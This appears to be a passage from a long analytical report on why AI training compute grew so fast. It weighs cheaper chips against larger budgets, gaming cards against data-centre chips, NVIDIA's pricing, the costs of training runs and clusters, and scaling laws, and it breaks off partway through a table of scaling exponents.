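The last two columns are in orders of magnitude, and a negative number means that compute became more expensive. The bottom row is misleading because it compares the purchase price of two cards with a rental price that includes buildings, electricity and Google's profit. The top row relies on a 25-year trend, although prices had been falling more slowly in the years before Carey wrote. In the other rows, cheaper compute accounts for between none and a sixth of the growth. Even in the top row it accounts for less than a quarter, so spending mattered more under every method.

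The chips became much faster, but each one also cost much more, so compute per dollar rose little. If $25 million bought 2,000 TPUs along with their servers and network, each TPU cost $12,500, compared with $499 for a GTX 580.

Gaming cards had already made their largest contribution by 2012, a one-time gain of about tenfold over CPUs. After that, budgets grew quickly because they started so low. Spending on a single run could rise 100,000-fold from $7.50 to $750,000, which was still a small sum for Google. On Epoch AI's trend line for 124 milestone systems, the compute for a typical final run cost two cents in 2009 and $80,000 in 2022.

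But AlexNet was an unusually cheap starting point. Google's 2011 experiment with 1,000 ordinary servers would have cost about $8,000 on the same two-year basis, assuming $2,000 a server, and $1.4 million is only 170 times that. There was already room to spend more before AlexNet, and Google had used some of it on CPUs. University groups had less money, and even a group that could afford 100 GPUs in 2012 would have had trouble training one network on all of them.

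A second hardware overhang, inside Google, may also account for some of the later spending. AlphaZero's games ran on first-generation TPUs, which Google had designed for inference, or running finished networks, in its own services. Playing a game only requires running the network, so these chips could help with training. OpenAI noted in 2018 that companies could repurpose their chips for training because most neural-network computing still went into inference. The calculation in dollars counts those chips as spending even if Google would have bought them anyway.

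### A longer record and a slower trend

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 systems. They chose systems that were widely cited, historically important or better than earlier ones, and divided them into three eras.

| Era | Systems fitted | Doubling time, months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
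| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

The first era supports the view that spending made the difference later. Training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law for half a century, as one would expect if researchers kept buying better computers on fairly steady budgets. OpenAI had found a similar two-year doubling time when it extended its own record back to 1959, and that record shows little sign of the "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed.

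The third era overlaps with the second. Sevilla and colleagues argue that from late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, a few large companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the main trend. The compute used to train ordinary systems kept growing at its previous rate.

When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the larger data set isn't the main reason their other doubling times are longer. A single trend could have slowed after 2017. They prefer the explanation that OpenAI drew one line through ordinary systems at the beginning and exceptionally large ones at the end, which made the line too steep. Without the large-scale systems, the doubling time for the same period is 4.5 months.

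"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" argues for two trends, one for large-scale systems and one for the rest, because companies suddenly became willing to spend more and the record for training compute rose little afterwards. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. But the large-scale systems were first picked out by eye and a statistical threshold was then chosen to match, and the paper describes the distinction as uncertain. Other reasonable thresholds changed the doubling times only slightly.

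Epoch AI later left AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, out of its trend for the largest models because the two systems used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterward.

At a doubling time of 4.5 months, compute would have grown about 12,000-fold, or 4.1 orders of magnitude, in the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The other 1.4 orders of magnitude in the 300,000-fold figure come from ending the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large project. With prices falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, cheaper compute accounts for 10% to 31% of the 4.1 orders of magnitude, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

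## Why did training outgrow gaming cards, and what happened to the discount?

AlexNet was already too big for one gaming card, so its creators split the network across two. Later models needed far more memory, and much faster links between chips than video games require. Gaming cards still offer cheap arithmetic, but developers of the largest models can use little of it. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep data centres from buying the cheaper cards.

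### Memory and links

A card that trains a network has to store more than the weights. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter. The weight itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which tells the program how to change the weight to reduce the error, takes another 2. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages that control the size of each update take 8. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, this gives:

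**175 × 10^9 parameters × 16 bytes = 2.8 × 10^12 bytes, or 2.8 terabytes**

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best gaming card in 2023, has 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so holding the model would take 117 of them. The A100, the data-centre chip that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, has up to 80 GB, so 35 would be enough. Both counts leave out the intermediate results that each layer produces, which also take up memory. Counted the same way, AlexNet's 60 million parameters would need less than 1 GB.

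At $1,599 each, 117 RTX 4090s cost about $187,000, while 35 A100s with about the same total memory cost $525,000 at roughly $15,000 each. Memory size alone would therefore not have ruled out gaming cards, but they run into problems when they have to work together.

Splitting only the data between cards no longer works, because every card would need a full copy of the model. Developers therefore split the model too. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few layers and passes its results to the next card. Some cards sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and the number of layers limits the pipeline's length. In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every layer, so the cards must combine their partial results many times in each training step.

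If eight cards split every layer of GPT-3 between them, each card has to send about 16.5 megabytes of data per token during training. The model has 96 layers and represents each token as 12,288 numbers, which take up 24.6 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. For each token, the cards have to add up their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With the usual method, each card sends 1.75 times the size of one partial result each time, so the total is 24.6 × 1.75 × 4 × 96 kilobytes per token.

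The arithmetic takes 6 × 175 billion operations per token, or about 131 billion for each of the eight cards. At 16-bit precision, the RTX 4090 reaches at best about 330 TFLOP/s and the A100 reaches 312, so either card needs about 0.4 milliseconds. An A100 can send 300 GB per second to the other cards, so its share of the traffic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. An RTX 4090 can send only 32 GB per second, so its share takes 0.5 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. The next calculation usually has to wait for the sum, so at these speeds the gaming cards would be idle for more than half the time and the A100s for about an eighth of it.

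Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A PlayStation 5 performs about 10^13 FLOP/s, so 250,000 of them running at full speed could have done that much arithmetic in three months, and Sony had already sold more than 38 million. But home internet connections could not have carried the data traffic. Leaked details suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, and by a rough estimate these exchanged five times as much data during the run as all consumers sent over the internet in 2022. The gaming hardware overhang was still enormous in operations per second, but developers could not use much of it for their largest training runs.

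### What the higher price pays for

The table compares the RTX 4090 with the A100 and its successor, the H100, at 2023 prices. The two data-centre prices are estimates. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| | RTX 4090 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,599 | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits, trillion operations/s | 661 | 624 | 1,979 |
| Memory, GB | 24 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory speed, TB/s | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
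| Link speed, GB/s | 64 | 600 | 900 |
| Dollars per trillion operations/s | 2.4 | 24 | 12 |
| Dollars per GB of memory | 67 | 188 | 300 |
| Dollars per GB/s of link speed | 25 | 25 | 27 |

At 8-bit precision, the gaming card has slightly more raw processing power than the A100 and costs about a tenth as much. But the A100 has to use whole numbers at that precision, and it is not clear that developers could train a large model that way. At 16 bits, the gaming card at best matches the A100, but the A100 still costs about ten times as much per operation.

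One explanation is that data-centre buyers pay mainly for memory and communication. The price per unit of link speed is nearly the same for all three chips, while the price per operation varies tenfold. Memory is expensive because of its speed rather than its size, since 80 GB of ordinary computer memory would have cost about $164. Spending has also shifted towards links. In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA's sales of data-centre networking equipment tripled from a year earlier to $14.8 billion, while its sales of data-centre computing hardware rose 77% to $60.4 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, considers link and packaging design as important to chip designers as processing speed.

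The rival explanation is market power. NVIDIA had few serious competitors in 2023, and data centres needed its chips badly enough to pay far more than the cost of making them. The match between price and link speed fits this explanation too, since a seller with little competition can charge most for the features its richest customers can't do without. NVIDIA also decides which features its gaming cards have. The RTX 3090, from 2020, had a connector for a fast direct link to a second card, and NVIDIA left it off the 4090.

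A rough calculation suggests that higher production costs and a higher profit margin both contributed to the price gap. The H100 cost 15 times as much as the RTX 4090 and was three times as fast, so its price per operation was five times as high. If NVIDIA's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) was 75–80% on the H100 and 40–50% on the RTX 4090, an H100 would cost $4,800 to $6,000 to make and an RTX 4090 $800 to $960. Per operation, the H100 would then cost 1.7 to 2.5 times as much to make. On a logarithmic scale, production costs explain between a third and just over half of the gap in price per operation, and the higher margin explains the rest.

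Those margins are guesses, because NVIDIA doesn't publish them for individual products, but its overall margin is consistent with them. In early 2017, when gaming was its main business, NVIDIA expected a gross margin of just under 60%, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results*. By April 2026, when data centres brought in 92% of revenue, the margin was 75%. There is also some evidence against high margins, because Google's TPU v4 was comparable to the A100 and rented for about the same price per hour, so a second supplier had not brought the price down. Either such chips are expensive to build and run, or Google also charged as much as customers would pay.

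### How NVIDIA kept the markets apart

Charging two prices for similar chips works only if the customers who pay more can't switch to the cheaper product. NVIDIA used to rely on double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, to separate the two groups of customers. It artificially limited this arithmetic on GeForce, its gaming line, according to Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres*. Neural networks work well with much less precision, so the limit did not deter people who wanted to train them. NVIDIA could not slow down the arithmetic used in training without also slowing down games, as bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* pointed out.

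In late 2017 NVIDIA added a clause to the licence for its drivers, the software a card needs to run. The clause prohibited using GeForce and Titan drivers in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Sakura Internet, a Japanese data-centre company, dated the change to 30 November and stopped offering new servers with Titan X cards, according to TechPowerUp (2017). The Register (2018) found a copy of the licence dated 31 December that lacked the clause. The November date is probably right, because Sakura's notice described the clause ten days before 31 December, and the copy may have been an older version.

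NVIDIA said its licence excluded data centres because it had not built GeForce and Titan cards for them, while many observers thought it wanted customers to buy the more expensive Tesla line, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The licence's exception for blockchain weakens NVIDIA's explanation, because cryptocurrency miners also ran large numbers of cards around the clock.

At the time, a high-end GeForce card cost more than $700 and a Tesla V100 nearly $10,000, according to Fortune (2018). A seller can earn more by keeping both prices. Suppose 100 gamers will pay up to $700 each for a card, and data centres will pay up to $10,000 each for ten cards. A single price of $700 brings in $77,000, and a single price of $10,000 brings in $100,000 but loses every gamer. Charging both prices brings in $170,000. Notebookcheck made a similar argument about the licence, saying that NVIDIA couldn't raise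 GeForce prices without becoming less competitive in games, so it had to move data centres to other products.

The clause probably made little difference to the largest training runs, which needed the memory and links of data-centre chips anyway. It mattered more to companies that rented out servers full of gaming cards and their customers. University groups could still get the discount on a small scale. NVIDIA told The Register that most academic projects were too small to count as data centres, and that it would work with users who broke the terms.

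### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Data-centre customers also paid for chips with more and more circuitry designed for neural networks. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the company's chips in *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference. When running a trained network, the K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, while the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many.

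| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 1.2 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.3 |
| All four together | 1,000 | 3.0 |

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuit about 16 times smaller. The Next Platform attributes only a fourfold gain to shorter numbers, which matches the reduction in bits, and a factor of 100 to chip architecture. In both accounts, manufacturing contributes a factor of 2.5 and everything else a combined 400, so they differ only in how they divide the 400.

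Shorter formats can't provide such gains for much longer. NVIDIA has since moved to 4-bit numbers, and Dally later reported a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, with a factor of 32 coming from number formats. Engineers can halve 4 bits only twice before each number is a single bit, and accuracy is likely to suffer well before that. NVIDIA's 4-bit format recovers some accuracy by giving each small group of numbers its own scale, which makes it about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit format.

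Specialised instructions also have diminishing returns. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction contains. Dally's earlier slides for OC ACM, a computing society, describe specialised instructions as a way to spread this overhead over more work. If the overhead uses as much energy as 20 multiplications, an instruction that does one multiplication uses the energy of 21. An instruction that does 64 uses 1.3 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. Larger instructions can't bring that ratio below one, so most of the possible saving has already been made.

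Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's chips can double their speed if half the weights in each small group are zero. Skipping more would require networks that still work with even fewer nonzero weights. Training runs seldom use sparsity, and without it the H100 is about 500 times as fast as the K20X, rather than 1,000 times.

Smaller transistors have contributed little, though manufacturers can keep shrinking them for a while yet. Over the decade, the industry's move from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one gave NVIDIA a 2.5-fold gain. At that rate, another thousandfold gain from manufacturing alone would take about 75 years.

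NVIDIA's engineers may find new tricks. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law* on NVIDIA's blog, says each new processor now requires new inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on smaller and faster transistors. That makes future gains harder to predict than they were under Moore's law. Dally's figures measure speed per chip, not per dollar. Compute per dollar, growing 1.4-fold a year, rises only 29-fold in a decade.

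### From games to data centres

Data centres now bring in almost all of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA stopped reporting gaming separately in 2026 and now includes it in "Edge Computing", along with workstations, cars and robots. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) confirms that the new category equals the sum of the four older non-data-centre categories, so figures from before and after the change can be compared.

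| Quarter ending | Data centres, $ billion | Everything else, $ billion | Data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 7% |
| January 2017 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 14% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 91% |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 6.4 | 92% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 8.2 | 93% |

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue grew about 1,100-fold in less than eleven years, while the rest of its revenue grew about sixfold. Gaming grew too. It brought in $810 million in the January 2016 quarter and, according to NVIDIA, $11.4 billion in the full fiscal year to January 2025. In the next fiscal year, the last with a separate gaming figure, gaming brought in $16 billion and data centres $193.7 billion, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center revenue*.

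NVIDIA now earns so much of its revenue from data centres that AI customers, not gamers, have to cover most of the development cost. Gaming sales still help cover the cost of shared designs and software, but they're too small to provide another large discount.

### Gamers compete with AI for memory

By 2026 AI was making gaming hardware more expensive. Gaming cards and data-centre chips use different kinds of memory, but the same few manufacturers make most of both. NVIDIA's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

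By the spring, the RTX 5090, which launched in January 2025 at $1,999, was selling for over $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. Doubling the price halves the computation each dollar buys, so even small research groups that could do all their work on gaming cards lost part of their discount.

NVIDIA said high memory and system prices weakened demand for consumer PCs, in commentary on the April quarter that Wccftech reproduced. NVIDIA also reportedly cut the supply of gaming cards because memory was scarce. It has not confirmed such a cut, which would be a separate explanation from weaker demand.

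NVIDIA's revenue figures don't show whether it is selling fewer gaming cards. Edge Computing revenue was 42% higher in the October 2026 quarter than a year earlier, but the category includes workstations, which had driven its growth in the spring. NVIDIA could also earn more from gaming while selling fewer cards if each one cost more.

AI customers may soon face higher prices too. NVIDIA has been absorbing some of the extra cost of components to honour existing orders, which it expects will reduce its gross margin from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, but hasn't said which products will become more expensive or by how much. If Newman is right about spare factory capacity, rising memory prices suggest that this capacity is running out, at least until new memory factories open.

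## How fast has the cost of training risen, and what is the money spent on?

Once developers had outgrown gaming cards, most of the growth in compute had to come from larger budgets. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly those budgets rose, using 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models that had used the most training compute when it came out.

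### Three ways to price a model

Their preferred method uses the purchase price of the chips, servers and network to calculate how much value this hardware loses during the training run, then adds the cost of electricity. A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by a cloud company's hourly price. The most detailed method also counts experiments and research staff, but it requires so much information that they applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

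| Method | Models | Growth in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and electricity | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| Hardware and electricity, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |

Costs estimated from rental prices were about twice as high on average, because those prices include the cloud company's profit and large developers usually own their hardware or negotiate a discount. The growth rate hardly changes, since a constant markup doesn't affect growth.

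The TPUs are a bigger problem because Google didn't sell them in those years, so they have no market price. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an equivalent GPU, then used a value in between, about $5,200. The cost estimates for 19 of the 41 models rest on guesses of this kind. The rate of 3.0 is therefore a better guide for developers who buy their chips, while the rate of 2.4 describes the whole frontier only if the guesses are about right.

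Chips made up 44% of the cost of an average final run. The rest of the server took 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Staff make up much more of the cost when the whole development of a model is counted. For the four models studied in detail, research staff (including equity) accounted for 29–49% of that cost, hardware for 47–64% and electricity for only 2–6%. None of these figures includes data-centre buildings or the cost of acquiring training data.

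GPT-4 had the most expensive final run in the sample, at $40 million. If that cost grew 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Newer figures point to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rise in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million. That is 12.5 times the cost of GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or growth of 3.0 times a year. If the Grok 4 figure reflects rental prices, it should be compared with GPT-4's cost at rental prices, about $80 million, and the growth was only 2.2 times a year.

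### One run and the cluster it needs

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, counting only what the run used up. The hardware had to be bought before the run could start, and it cost about $800 million, 20 times as much.

The link between them is depreciation. If new chips offer 1.38 times as much compute per dollar each year, a chip bought a year ago is worth only 1/1.38, or 72%, of what it cost. Over a short period the loss is close to 32% a year, which gives:

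**cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32**

Suppose that GPT-4's chips were two years old when training began and that training took three months. The $800 million of hardware would have been worth about $420 million by then, and the run would have used up $34 million of that (420 × 0.25 × 0.32). Electricity, at 9% of the total, brings the cost to $37 million, close to the published estimate. The owner would still have had hardware worth over $380 million afterwards, which could run experiments or serve customers.

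The estimated cost of a single run depends heavily on the accounting rule. The AlexNet estimate assumed that hardware lasts two years and loses value evenly. On that basis, using GPT-4's cluster for three months would cost an eighth of $800 million, or $100 million. A growth rate is more reliable than any single figure, provided the same rule applies to every model.

A developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one. OpenAI did this in 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, it owned little AI hardware and used data centres owned by Microsoft. The cloud company then has to find the capital, and it will want some assurance that the hardware will stay in use after the run ends. How much further a developer can raise its spending therefore depends on its access to a cluster as well as on the cost of one run.

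### Why better chips don't stop the bill from rising

Epoch AI's newest study of price-performance covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Between the first quarter and the last, it rose 2.5-fold, which is 40% a year rather than 49%, so the rate depends a good deal on how one fits a line to the twelve quarters. The older rate of 38%, which Cottier's team used for depreciation, also falls inside the new interval, so the evidence that chips are improving faster than before is weak.

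The study measures a chip's performance by multiplying its speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones therefore scores the same for both. Training compute counts every operation equally, regardless of number length, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can gain up to another factor of two, but only once.

Buyers also pay very different prices for performance. In late 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much. Part of the TPU's advantage comes from Google paying its manufacturing partners' prices, without NVIDIA's premium on data-centre chips. An outside customer would probably get less performance per dollar from the TPU than Google does.

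Training compute has grown much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If utilisation stays the same, dividing this by the growth in compute per dollar (5 ÷ 1.49) gives growth in spending of about 3.4 times a year, close to the measured 3.5. In logarithms, cheaper compute accounts for 25% of the growth in compute and higher spending for 75%, similar to the 21% and 79% split for 2010 to 2022. GPT-4 and Grok 4 also fit this pattern. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and cost 12.5 times as much, because each dollar bought twice as much compute.

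Developers pay much more when they scale up compute quickly. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to the cost of training if chips improve by 49% a year.

| Time taken to reach ten times the compute | Gain in compute per dollar | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years (current pace) | 1.8× | 5.7× |
| 3 years | 3.3× | 3.0× |
| 5.8 years | 10× | none |

A laboratory willing to wait almost six years could increase its training compute tenfold without spending more, but its competitors would have made four tenfold increases by then.

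The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which are not always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. Companies that build leading models with less compute than the trend implies avoid some of the growth in cost, at least for the final training run.

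### What clusters cost

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 clusters of AI chips that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

| Leading clusters | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
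| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power needed | 2.0× |

The hardware cost per chip rose by about 19% a year (1.9 ÷ 1.6), so developers were buying more chips and paying more for each. The leading machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts (MW). Pilz and colleagues think their data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, though it includes about half of the clusters behind the 25 largest training runs.

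The cost of training runs has risen faster than the cost of clusters because the runs have also become longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Using a cluster that costs 1.9 times as much for 1.4 times as long makes a run 2.7 times as expensive, in the middle of the estimates above. Longer runs use more compute without requiring more chips, but Epoch AI calculates that lengthening them stops being worthwhile at about nine months, which leading models may reach around 2027. After that, compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if clusters grow faster than they have so far.

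The largest sites had passed a gigawatt (1,000 MW) by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in early November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest. These figures count only the power available to computing equipment, so they slightly understate the growth since the first Colossus.

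The pace has picked up since Pilz and colleagues' data ended. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, a 2.3-fold increase each year. But a data centre differs from a training cluster because its owner may also use it to run experiments and serve customers, and the buildings on one site don't always share a network.

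Stargate Abilene had cost $23.4 billion by late October, when 618 MW were running, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* projects $31.2 billion for the full 824 MW. Extrapolating from Colossus's hardware cost at 1.9 times a year gives about $20 billion by November 2026. Abilene's higher cost is compatible with that estimate because it also includes buildings and power equipment.

If the trends they found continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading cluster in June 2030 to have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. That projection looks less extravagant now than it did beside a $7 billion machine, because Epoch AI expects one site, Microsoft's Fairwater, to cost more than $100 billion when finished.

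Electricity is a small part of the cost of even a one-gigawatt data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre of that size costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. A company that can afford the chips can fairly easily afford the power, though it may have difficulty getting a grid connection.

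### Experiments cost more than the final run

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, researchers train smaller models to test ideas, generate artificial training data, and build models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how three companies divide their spending between the final run and other work.

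| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figure combines press reports with guesswork. Investors' documents from 2024 listed $3 billion for training compute and another $1 billion for research compute charged to that year. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute, which brought the total to $5 billion. Serving customers cost another $1.8 billion.

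GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 give a cost of $390 million. The top of every range gives $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute. The exact share is uncertain, but final runs almost certainly made up a minority of that spending.

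The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their totals are more reliable than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each final run. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

A company that follows others already knows which methods work and can skip some experiments, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

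These shares suggest that earlier estimates of the full cost of a model were too low. Cottier's team assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten. Some of the gap is because a company's total includes research for later models, while Cottier's team tried to count only the work that led to one model.

Research budgets have kept growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Using these accounts, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half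 of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier.

Salaries seem to be growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts for 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million. Staff made up 25% of the combined total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, below the 29–49% that Cottier's team found for older models, even though the newer figures include employees who do no research. However, these are different companies, and Chinese salaries may be lower.

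### What the companies haven't disclosed

There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any frontier model released in 2026 whose developer keeps the weights private. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fivefold trend has held since July 2025.

If it has, the largest run of November 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP and, with costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, would cost $2.7 billion. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which could complete the run in about 100 days at a third of peak speed. But the whole site would have to work on one model, and there is no public evidence that any company has done this.

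Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on the forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027. If the company spent the same share of its $5.9 billion on final runs as the three companies above, between 9.6% and 22.6%, its final runs in the first half of 2026 cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in total. At the top of that range, a single run could have cost $1 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected runs of nearly that size in 2024, when OpenAI's final runs probably cost about half as much in total.

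## What does each further tenfold increase in compute buy, and can better algorithms replace it?

At the current pace, a tenfold increase in compute makes a training run almost six times as expensive. It lowers the model's prediction error by a small and fairly predictable amount, but the resulting gain in useful ability is harder to measure. Since 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from new training methods, so it matters whether better methods could replace further increases in compute.

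### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

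**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

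More compute can reduce only the two penalties, which together make up the reducible error. A developer has to divide the compute C between model size and data, since C ≈ 6ND. Under the best division, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate:

**reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)**

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving that error takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

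The published values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They had noticed that the original fit implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their results. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by 34%, and halving that error takes about 49 times as much compute.

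Other experiments give less encouraging exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 for much smaller models and cites a study that found 0.092 to 0.106.

| Fit | Exponent | Cut in reducible error from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
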